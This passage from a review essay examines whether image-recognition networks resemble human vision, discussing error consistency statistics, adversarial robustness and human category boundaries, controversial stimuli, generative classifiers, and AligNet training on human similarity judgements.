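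Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5. With 400 trials, the confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so it would be about 0.13 with 1,000 trials and 0.1 with 1,600. The benchmark has only 160 to 640 images for each strength of an alteration, although averaging over many such sets makes the final score more precise.

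They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy of around 75% and no higher than 90%. An observer who is 95% correct on 160 images makes only eight errors, so one or two images can change kappa a great deal. Images that people get right half the time would be ideal for separating which images a model gets wrong from its overall accuracy, because kappa would then equal the share of copied results even for a model with a different accuracy.

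### Newer models

Researchers still use the 2021 benchmark, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used 14 of the benchmark's sets to test 31 models, mostly of designs from 2022 or earlier. They grouped the images by how far each alteration lowered human accuracy, and left out those on which people were only guessing. CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately difficult images, but less human-like errors on harder ones. Models trained with captions, such as CLIP, did well on both, but none came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. A ranking therefore depends on the difficulty of the images as well as their number.

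Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, found a smaller gap on one task with newer models. They tested 45 models, including 23 closed ones such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier studies. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten people, who averaged 72%. Only four of those models had a kappa with people at least as high as the average between two people, which was 0.489. The median kappa among the other 30 was 78% of that human average.

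Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59. These scores do not make the models' errors more human than a person's. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the average of the other nine, the scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Scores for pairs of people varied even more, from 0.150 to 0.812, so the average of 0.489 is a loose standard for human-like errors.

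Eighty images is also far fewer than the recommended 1,000 trials. For a single pair of observers like those in the simulation, the interval would be about 0.45 wide. Comparing a model with ten people reduces the noise in the human answers, but the model's score still depends on a few errors. The study gives good evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee human-like errors, but weaker evidence about which models make them.

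Silhouettes may also be an unusually favourable test. They were among the five image sets on which, in 2021, more accurate networks already made more human-like errors. The gap between models and people narrowed less for noise, low contrast and most other alterations, which Athreya and Malladi did not test.

### When both are wrong

Error consistency records whether two observers were both wrong, but not whether they gave the same wrong answer. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) compare a system that mistakes bears for cats with one that mistakes them for books. If both fail on the same photographs, they have the same error consistency with a person who mistakes those bears for cats, although only the first system gives the same wrong answer as the person.

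Their alternative, *misclassification agreement*, uses only the images that both observers got wrong. It applies the kappa formula to the labels they gave:

(share with the same wrong label − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

In the earlier example, the two observers shared eight errors. Suppose they would give the same wrong label on one of the eight by chance. If their labels match on six, misclassification agreement is (0.75 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125), or 0.71. If they match on one, misclassification agreement is zero. Error consistency is 0.25 in both cases. But misclassification agreement needs even more data, because it discards 92 of the 100 images.

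The two measures often diverge. In the 2024 study, some pairs of observers had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on badly damaged images. The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues found this pattern among people looking at very faint images. The participants largely agreed on which images were recognisable, but their wrong guesses had little in common. On moderately difficult images, by contrast, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, although their error consistency was lower than people's.

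Even a model's own repeated answers can differ in this way. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six VLMs answered each path-following question three times with a sequence of colours. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.78 between its runs, but when two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time. That is still far above chance, given how many sequences are possible.

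So when two observers both mislabel an image, each puts it on the wrong side of a category boundary, but not necessarily the same one. With only two labels, the boundary must be the same, because an observer who doesn't label a duck "duck" must label it "rabbit". Both measures still require a correct answer, which an image halfway between a duck and a rabbit may not have.

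## Do models that resist attacks share human boundaries?

An adversarial attack is a search for a slightly altered version of a photograph that changes a network's answer but not a person's. If a network's boundaries matched people's exactly, no such image would exist and every attack would fail. But a network that resists attacks may not share people's boundaries, because its answers can stay the same near every test photograph while its boundaries differ from people's farther away.

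### Are human-like networks harder to attack?

Real networks resemble people only to some degree, and those that resemble people more are not necessarily more resistant to attacks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared resemblance and resistance across 118 networks from the Brain-Score benchmark. They used 106 tests of three kinds. Neural tests compare a network's activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, behavioural tests compare its answers with people's, and engineering tests mostly measure performance, for example on distorted images. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on each network, changing each pixel value by at most a quarter, a half or one brightness step out of 255.

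Average scores predicted little of the variation in accuracy under attack. The neural average explained at most 13% of it, a correlation of about 0.36. The behavioural average explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the other two. The engineering average explained the most, up to 27%. Many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with accuracy under the stronger attacks.

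A few individual tests predicted robustness much better, including two that compare networks with the responses of early visual areas to textures, and three that score a network higher for choosing the shape in cue-conflict images. Picking the best few of 106 tests overstates how well they predict robustness, though, because some will do well by luck.

The cue-conflict result may also reflect the mix of networks. The 118 include several ResNet-50s trained to resist attacks and several networks trained with AdvProp, another method that uses adversarial images. Adversarial training raises both shape bias and resistance to attack, so a few such networks can produce a correlation between the two. Suppose ten of the 118 had this training and averaged 40 points higher than the rest in shape bias and 35 points higher in accuracy under attack. Suppose also that the two scores are unrelated within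 each group, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. The correlation across all 118 would still be 0.66, although shape bias would not predict which of the other 108 networks were harder to attack. Hoak and colleagues did not report separate correlations for networks with and without adversarial training.

The researchers may also have weakened the link by leaving out seven "VOne" networks, whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex. They excluded these networks because AutoAttack could not run on them. Earlier work had found such networks unusually robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect that the attacks in those tests were too weak, but if the networks are robust, leaving them out removed some of the best evidence for a connection.

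### Changes that people see too

The case that attack-resistant networks are more human-like rests largely on experiments that test the same attacks on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) took photographs of nine kinds of animal and used versions of ResNet-50 to calculate small changes that would alter the network's answer. People then saw each changed image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine animals.

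The researchers measured the size of a change by squaring the change to each of the image's 150,528 colour values, which run from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. By this measure, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people still recognise a photograph after random changes of up to 30. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift every colour value by about 20 on a 0-to-255 scale.

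Changes of this size calculated from an ordinary ResNet-50 barely affected people's choices. Those calculated from a version trained to resist attacks led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect.

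People were still harder to sway than networks, needing about twice as large a change as a second robust ResNet-50 did. Training against larger attacks did not always make the images more effective. Training against attacks of size 3 gave the most effective images, ahead of size 10 and far ahead of size 1.

These results show that robust networks and people share some of the directions in which a photograph turns into something else. But the method follows only directions the network is sensitive to, so it can't reveal changes that matter to people but not to the network. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) later applied the idea to models of particular brain regions. Robust models again produced interpretable changes, which matched each region's known function, but the study left tests on people to later experiments.

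### Images that only a network recognises

Networks can also fail by ignoring differences that people notice. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with *model metamers*, which are images or sounds that produce almost the same activity at some stage of a network as a natural image or sound. To make a metamer of a cat photograph, a program starts with random noise and adjusts it until the network's activity at the chosen stage matches its activity for the photograph. Later stages receive only that activity, so the network also labels the metamer "cat". If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would see a cat too.

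For ordinary networks, metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, but many from late stages looked like noise, and people's accuracy at sorting them into 16 categories fell almost to chance. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with networks that recognise spoken words. Training on repainted photographs, which raises shape bias, made no difference.

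Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Across 26 vision networks, robustness correlated with metamer recognisability at 0.73. Most of that correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training, as in the hypothetical pool of 118. In a set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Two altered versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

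Feather and colleagues explain the mismatch by distinguishing two requirements. A robust network must give the same label to all the images that people cannot tell apart from a given cat photograph. A network passes the metamer test only if people see a cat in all the images that it treats as equivalent to that photograph. A network can meet the first requirement and fail the second by classifying many images as cats that people would not.

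When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network.

### Making two networks disagree

Researchers can test networks against each other because the networks have different peculiarities. A *controversial stimulus* is an image generated so that two models confidently give it different labels. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced the method in *Controversial stimuli* to find out which of several networks best predicts human answers. If one network labels an image 7 and another labels it 3, people can't agree with both, so their answers count against at least one. An ordinary attack relies on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct label unchanged. With controversial stimuli, people supply the label after the image is generated, so the image can differ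 from a photograph by any amount.

To make an image that network A calls 7 and network B calls 3, a program starts with noise and gradually changes it to raise the score

min[P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)]

P_A(7) is the probability network A gives that a 7 is present, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, while B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.90. The score is the smallest of these, 0.80, so an image can't score high through one network's confidence alone. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

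The experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs from ten categories. Images made to get two ordinary networks to disagree usually meant nothing to people. When the program paired an ordinary network with a robust one, people tended to classify the images as the robust one did, but images made with two robust networks were often unrecognisable too.

A network that labels meaningless noise as a lion clearly differs from a person, but this error is little evidence of where the network draws the line between a lion and a ship, because classifiers mainly learn to tell objects from one another, not from noise.

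### Four robust networks against sixty people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for controversial stimuli that contain object-like forms. They chose four networks trained to resist changes of up to four brightness steps per colour value: two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

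Instead of adjusting pixels, the researchers adjusted the input to BigGAN, a program that had learned to generate images like those in ImageNet. Its input consisted of 128 numbers that vary the picture and two that set the mixture of two categories, such as lion and container ship. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 inputs per round, kept adjusting its search towards the better ones, and stopped after at most 500 rounds. It minimised

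−log P_A(lion) − log P_B(ship)

With natural logarithms, this is 0.21 if each network gives its own target a probability of 0.9. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 4.6, so the search has to satisfy both networks.

The researchers used six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories, drawn from four animals and four kinds of vehicle. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, so every image had ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target labels with no time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

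The table shows how often each network's choice matched a person's on the 504 images that targeted that network.

| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

All four networks agreed with people at chance level. By contrast, the majority vote of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks agreed with people only 45% to 55% of the time even on images that all ten people labelled alike, and 48% to 53% of the time when people said they were certain.

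On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two CNNs resembled humans slightly, with ResNet-101 scoring 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

### Did the method force this result?

Whatever people answer, the four networks must match human answers 50% of the time on average. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, and people have to choose one of those two labels, so every human answer matches exactly one network. If one network matches 58% of the answers, the other matches 42%. Each network is also paired with each of the other three on the same number of images, so every network counts equally in the average.

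The individual scores could have differed from 50%. Suppose ResNet-101 had human boundaries and matched 86% of people's answers against each of the other three models. Each of those models would then match 14% against ResNet-101. If they matched 50% against one another, each would average (14 + 50 + 50)/3, or 38%.

Reznik and colleagues confirmed with a simulation that a network can agree with people more often than chance on images that target it, provided that it shares their boundaries. For each network, they generated answers from imaginary participants whose preferences followed that network, with enough randomness to make them disagree as much as real people do. Each network agreed with the participants modeled on it 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the images that targeted it.

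The four networks scored about equally, so none is much more human-like than the others on these images. The scores do not measure how human-like the four are as a group, because any four equally human-like networks would score about 50% each. The agreement among people is stronger evidence on that question. If both networks in a pair had boundaries close to the human one, the images that separated them would also lie close to it, and people would often be divided. People mostly agreed, so at least one network in each pair must often have had a boundary far from the human one.

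The search also looks for the worst cases, so it proves that serious failures exist but not how common they are. People might have similar weak spots, but nobody can search an individual's brain to find them. It is therefore not quite fair to compare a network that has been targeted this way with people who have not.

It is fairer to test each network only on images it played no part in making. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 65% and 72% of the time on images made with pairs of the other three. Another 17 robust networks, tested on all 1,008 images, agreed with a person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The average for these 17 networks was therefore a little over halfway from chance to the human level.

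The difference between 50% and 67% suggests that many of the failures are specific to individual networks, as Feather and colleagues found with metamers. The remaining 14 points are the better estimate of a general gap between robust networks and people, at least for these images. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since all 1,008 images had caused two robust networks to disagree.

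Across the 17 networks, neither of two measures of agreement with humans correlated significantly with accuracy under attack, accuracy on photographs or network size. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With so few networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant, even without correcting for multiple tests, so a moderate link is still possible.

The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. The earlier experiments suggest that it does, which is compatible with the large remaining gap that Reznik and colleagues report.

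### Why resisting small changes is not enough

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to its training photographs. Suppose images lie on a line from duck (0) to rabbit (1), with all the training photographs of ducks between 0 and 0.2 and all those of rabbits between 0.8 and 1. Training teaches the network to keep its answer when a photograph shifts by up to 0.05. A network that switches from "duck" to "rabbit" at 0.30 does this for every training photograph, and so does one that switches at 0.70. The two networks disagree on every image between those points, and neither matches a person who switches at 0.50.

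Training against larger changes would narrow the range of possible boundaries. A network that had to tolerate a move of 0.2 would need a boundary between 0.4 and 0.6. But larger changes to real images can alter what people see. Gaziv and colleagues used changes of size 30 to make most people see images of dogs as other animals. A network with the same output under every change of that size would still classify those images as dogs when most people no longer did. Golan and colleagues make the same objection to any fixed limit on the size of changes. The human boundary is close to a photograph in some directions and far from it in others, so resistance to all changes of one size is only a rough substitute for having that boundary.

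Networks behave even less like people on images unlike any photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) began with random noise and altered it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent ways the accepted images could vary. For images made of 3,072 colour values, the estimate was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and still about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with only about 10 for photographs of any one category.

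The comparison with photographs exaggerates the gap, because people would also accept drawings of cats and many other images that are not in the photograph collection. The images themselves are stronger evidence of a gap, since nearly all of those accepted by ordinary networks looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only for the most robust networks, and only in a few categories, such as horse and dog.

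Salvatore and colleagues also found that, among 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a less varied set of images. This is consistent with the lack of a trend in Reznik and colleagues' 17 networks, because those were all highly ranked for robustness, while the 18 ranged from no resistance to 71% accuracy under attack. Gaining some resistance may bring a network closer to people even if further gains have little effect.

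### Would generative classifiers do better?

Reznik and colleagues suggest changing what the network learns. An ordinary, *discriminative* classifier learns only which label goes with an image. A *generative classifier* learns what the images in each category look like and then works backwards to the label. If ducks and rabbits are equally common, the probability of "duck" for an image x is

P(duck | x) = p(x | duck) / [p(x | duck) + p(x | rabbit)]

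Here p(x | duck) is how likely the image would be among pictures of ducks. To estimate it well, the network has to learn what ducks look like in general, not just what separates them from rabbits in the training photographs. That knowledge could guide its answers on images where adversarial training does not.

The formula alone does not stop the classifier from confidently labeling meaningless images. Noise may be extremely unlikely as a picture of either animal, but if it is 100 times less likely as a rabbit than as a duck, the classifier still gives "duck" a probability of 99%. To reject the image, it would have to use the low likelihoods as well as their ratio.

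Golan and colleagues found some support for the generative approach. On digits, a generative classifier predicted people's judgements better than the eight other models, including two with adversarial training. On small photographs, the best model overall was a hybrid that had learned both to classify images and to model what they look like, followed by the robust networks. The hybrid clearly outperformed the robust networks on ordinary photographs, where a discriminative network did better still, but the hybrid and the robust networks did not differ significantly on the controversial images. All the models predicted people's judgements less well than other people's judgements did.

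These models differed in more than their training goal. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* avoids this problem by using one network design and varying only the balance between the two goals:

training goal = α × (modelling images) + (1 − α) × (classifying them)

The researchers rescaled the first part so that neither part dominated by its size alone, and trained networks at 11 values of α from 0 to 1. On each of six comparisons with people, including shape bias and error consistency, the best value lay between the two ends. This is weak evidence for a mixture, because nine of the 11 values are in between, and values picked at random would miss both ends on all six tests about 30% of the time. The clustering of the best values around 0.5 is better evidence. None of the six tests used controversial stimuli.

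Larger generative classifiers use diffusion models, which make pictures out of noise. To classify an image, the program adds noise to it and checks which label most helps the model predict that noise. Reznik and colleagues point to earlier findings that such classifiers have a human-like shape bias and make errors similar to people's. These classifiers are slow because the program tests every label, often dozens or hundreds of times. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built a generative classifier from a different kind of image generator that needed 89 times less computation for nearly the same accuracy. It lacked the robustness to distribution shift that researchers reported for diffusion models, so that robustness may not be a general property of generative classifiers.

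*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared diffusion classifiers with a version of CLIP that used the same text network. The diffusion classifiers were better at matching attributes to the right objects, but a picture's background influenced their answers considerably more. It is still unknown whether they would agree with people on controversial images from all of ImageNet.

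## Does matching human similarity judgements improve generalisation?

Researchers can train a network to judge similarity as people do, rather than to resist attacks. They hope it will then learn new categories from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why this might work. In one ImageNet classifier, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. If a lizard were the only example of "animal", software built on that network could easily label a pear an animal too. A network that kept lizards near other animals would avoid this mistake.

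### Why a half-aligned student might learn slowest

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that the benefit doesn't rise steadily with alignment. They treat learning from labels as a conversation between a teacher and a student. Only the teacher can see a new object, and the student must work out where it belongs among familiar ones. The teacher answers questions such as "Is it closer to the duck than to the teapot?", and each answer rules out some of the object's possible positions.

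If the two arrange objects differently, some of the teacher's answers will be wrong for the student. Let ε be the share of wrong answers. The conversation then works like a telephone line that randomly flips a share ε of the bits sent through it. According to information theory, each answer carries at most this much useful information, in bits:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With no wrong answers, C is 1. With 10% wrong, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers, with 30% wrong about 8 times as many, and with 40% wrong about 34 times as many. At 50%, the answers carry no information. Above 50%, they become useful again because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them, and so needs no more answers when 90% are wrong than when 10% are.

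Because labels can be translated into comparisons of this kind, Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted a U-shaped curve, in which networks with very high or very low alignment learn well from a few labelled examples and those in between learn badly.

### The test on 491 networks

To test the prediction, they compared 491 image networks with over 425,000 human similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. They also measured how well a simple classifier built on each network learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, when given 1 to 80 examples per category. The most aligned networks did best at every number of examples, and the least aligned did better than those in the middle.

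The table shows a similar pattern for accuracy on three difficult versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. Each row is an average over five networks.

| Alignment with people | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
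| Highest | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Closest to average | 10% | 39% | 27% |
| Lowest | 31% | 51% | 38% |

Comparing these groups exaggerates the relationship, because they contain only 15 of the 491 networks and differ in more than alignment. Across all the networks, after adjusting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between squared distance from average alignment and accuracy on these images was only 0.15 to 0.24. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned CIFAR-100 categories from one example each. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

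The upturn at the low end is also doubtful support for the theory. The theory predicts the worst performance at 50% agreement with people, the level a network would reach if its similarities were unrelated to theirs. To perform better with agreement below 50%, a network would have to be systematically opposite to people, for example by placing two ducks further apart than a duck and a teapot. But Sucholutsky and Griffiths centred their U on the average alignment of the 491 networks, which need not be 50% agreement. Their low-alignment networks may instead have represented other useful properties. All the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

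Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. The BEiT networks are good evidence that it is not necessary. Sufficiency is harder to establish from existing networks, because the same design choices can improve both alignment and generalisation. For example, networks trained first on a larger version of ImageNet tended to be better aligned and to learn better from few examples. To find out whether alignment itself helps, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on generalisation.

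### Training networks on artificial judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with a method called AligNet, which *Nature* published in 2025. The main obstacle was a shortage of human data, since the millions of odd-one-out judgements in THINGS cover only 1,854 pictures. So they used these judgements to build a model to stand in for human judges, which could label as many new pictures as they needed.

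They fitted a transformation of the representations of SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, to the THINGS judgements. A penalty limited how much the transformation rearranged items that were already close together. Fitting raised the network's agreement with people from 44% to 62%, near the noise ceiling of 67%. The targets were estimates of how likely people were to choose each item, so the fitted network, called the *teacher*, also learned which choices were uncertain.

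Next, the teacher sorted the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs into clusters. The researchers drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and calculated the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. If S(i, j) is the similarity of pictures i and j, the probability that k is the odd one out is

P(k) = exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

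Suppose the similarity is 2 for a dog and a cat, 1 for the dog and a fish, and 0 for the cat and the fish. The teacher then gives the fish a 67% probability of being the odd one out, the cat 24% and the dog 9%.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned other networks, the *students*, to reproduce these probabilities. A further penalty kept each student's internal settings close to their starting values, so that it would not lose what it had already learned.

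To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. "Coarse" triplets showed three different kinds of thing, "fine" triplets showed three examples of the same kind, and "class-boundary" triplets showed two examples of one kind and one of another. The table shows how often three of the students chose the same picture as most people, before and after fine-tuning.

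| Network | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 36% → 68% | 46% → 60% | 89% → 94% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
| SigLIP, a smaller version | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
| One person, compared with the others | 62% | 66% | 89% |

The coarse judgements improved most. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a VLM from 2025, matched people on 61% of the coarse triplets without any such training.

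The students score above the human figure on coarse and class-boundary triplets. That figure is how often one participant agreed with the majority of the other four who saw the same triplet. A model that always picked the most popular answer would score 100%, so the figure is not a noise ceiling in the usual sense, and exceeding it does not mean the students' judgements are more human-like than people's.

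Fine-tuning also made the students more likely to be uncertain about the triplets that people were uncertain about. The researchers used response time to estimate human uncertainty. For coarse triplets, the correlation between response time and the networks' uncertainty rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.4 or 0.5 (the main text and the supplement give different figures). Response time is only a rough measure, since its correlation with how much people disagreed about a triplet was just 0.33 to 0.44.

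### How much of the gain came from people?

AligNet also improved performance on tasks that did not involve imitating people. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top of it with one labelled example per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and on pictures of pets DINOv2's accuracy was 2.7 times as high as before.

Accuracy also rose for every network on BREEDS, a set of four tests of distribution shift. In these tests, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

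However, the students had learned from a strong network as well as from people, and copying a strong network can help by itself. To separate the two effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a version of the teacher that they had not fitted to human judgements. The human data greatly improved the students' agreement with people. ViT-B's accuracy on the THINGS judgements rose from 35% to 47% with the unfitted teacher and to 60% with the fitted one. The researchers also looked for pairs of pictures on which these two versions of ViT-B disagreed most, and every participant agreed more with the version based on human judgements.

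For learning from one example, most of the gain came from copying the teacher. The version based on human judgements had a small but fairly consistent further advantage, doing better in 80 of 110 comparisons. This is the best evidence that matching people improves generalisation, because the two versions differed only in the human data. It also shows that the effect is much smaller than a comparison with the original networks suggests.

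The cause of the gains on BREEDS is less certain. The researchers note that even the teacher improved after training on its own judgements of ImageNet pictures, and that some students outperformed it on one of the four tests. They take this as a hint that the human data mattered more here than the teacher did. But BREEDS tests broad categories, and the AligNet triplets train networks to group pictures into them, so the test resembles the training.

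A network trained from scratch on AligNet alone supports this reading. It did as well as the other students on two of the four BREEDS tests. But when learning ImageNet from one example per category, it scored 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. Human-like similarities therefore seem to help with broad groupings but cannot replace ordinary visual training.

### When matching people does not help

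The benefit depends on both the task and the network. On average, AligNet raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on corrupted photographs and by 1.4 points on artistic pictures, but SigLIP became slightly worse on both. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, mostly improved at learning from few examples and on BREEDS, but gained almost nothing or lost accuracy on the altered versions of ImageNet. The stronger of these image-and-text networks benefited less, so the average gains may not carry over to the best current models. However, larger versions of the ImageNet-trained transformer gained more than smaller ones, so stronger networks do not always benefit less.

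Careless use of human judgements can also do harm. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two networks directly on the THINGS judgements, without a teacher, the networks almost always became worse at learning ImageNet from one example. They even matched the THINGS judgements less well than the AligNet versions, apparently because they had overfitted to the small set of pictures.

An earlier study found a milder conflict. A transformation fitted only to human judgements matched people slightly better than one that also preserved each picture's nearest neighbours, but it did worse on other tasks. People's judgements of broad similarity contain little information about how to tell two species of bird apart, and a network that gives them too much weight can lose the ability to make such fine distinctions.

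A model that matches people on one kind of similarity may not match them on another. AligNet had very small effects on a test of which distorted image patch looks more like the original, and one network became worse on part of it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that some problems, such as predicting how proteins fold, depend on physical laws, and that human similarity judgements contain little information about those laws.

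### Do human-like networks agree with one another?

Two studies from 2026 connect human-likeness with agreement between networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* broke down the similarities between pictures in each of 162 networks into 50 *dimensions*, groupings of pictures such as food or round objects. A dimension's *universality* is how consistently it appears in the other networks. The most universal dimensions usually grouped pictures by meaning, while people could rarely see what the pictures in the least universal dimensions had in common.

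Networks with more universal dimensions also matched human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. But across 101 networks, universality had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04), so having the dimensions that predict human judgements did not guarantee better performance on that test.

The same study compared nine AligNet networks with their original versions and found that average odd-one-out accuracy rose from 0.480 to 0.579. Some improvement was likely, because the teacher had learned from the same collection of judgements. More informatively, the AligNet versions also better predicted neural activity in macaque visual cortex, with an average correlation of 0.404 against 0.352. Universality rose in eight of the nine networks. However, the study did not include students of the unfitted teacher, so copying a strong network may explain part of these gains too.

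In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared networks with one another and with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. Networks that better predicted human brain activity also agreed more with other networks and were more accurate on ImageNet.

All three measures were higher in networks with a low *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring representations vary. If the neighbours lie on a flat sheet, for example, the local dimension is two, even if the network represents each picture with hundreds of numbers.

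ImageNet accuracy, which Yu and colleagues call "generalisation", is a weaker test of it than learning from one example or handling a distribution shift, because the test photographs resemble the training photographs. Larger networks and larger training sets improved all three measures, so the correlations don't show that becoming more brain-like makes a network more accurate.

The two studies differ on whether agreement between networks correlates with ImageNet accuracy. Yu and colleagues mostly studied one family of networks, ConvNeXt, and found weaker correlations when they added three others. They also measured agreement differently, by how well one network's representations could predict another's, often using the most accurate network as the reference. The correlation may therefore hold mainly among similar networks, or only for some measures of agreement.

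### The best-fitting model may be the wrong one

All these arguments require a reliable way to tell which networks resemble people. Fitting a network to human data before scoring it makes this harder, because it makes different networks more alike. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* found this effect and also measured how often the procedure picks out the right network when researchers already know the answer.

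The study fitted 20 networks to the THINGS judgements and used each in turn to simulate human participants, with a realistic amount of disagreement. It then fitted all 20 networks from scratch to the simulated answers and checked which one predicted new answers best. If the method worked perfectly, the network that produced the answers would always predict best.

With a few thousand simulated judgements, the network that had produced them was correctly identified less than 20% of the time. The rate was still below 50% with about 100,000 judgements, and below 80% even with 4.2 million. These rates are far above the 5% expected by chance, but they are poor for such a large experiment. The errors were also systematic, since one version of CLIP was often identified as the source when another network had produced the judgements.

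Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but made the predictions less accurate. Researchers therefore have to trade off predicting human judgements well against learning which network resembles people. The problem is worse with real participants, because no candidate network is an exact copy of the human mind.

This does not undermine AligNet as a training method, since the teacher model only has to produce useful outputs. Sucholutsky and Griffiths avoided the problem by comparing the networks without fitting them to human data. Yu and colleagues fitted each network to the brain scans, which might blur the differences between networks in a similar way. The simulations covered only behaviour, so they can't show how serious the problem is for brain data.

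### Similarity without boundaries

These studies measured similarity, brain activity or accuracy, not where a category boundary lies. None presented a series of images that changed gradually from one category to another. The "class-boundary" triplets in AligNet's tests don't locate a boundary either, because they show ordinary photographs from two categories, such as two ducks and a rabbit. Observers can pick out the rabbit wherever they draw the boundary between the two animals.

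The tests of generalisation don't show where people draw category boundaries either. In the tests of learning from a few examples, a new classifier on top of the network sets the boundaries using the dataset's labels. The researchers score the classifier on how often it gives the correct label, not how often it switches categories where people do. Fine-tuning could improve that score while moving a boundary away from the human one.

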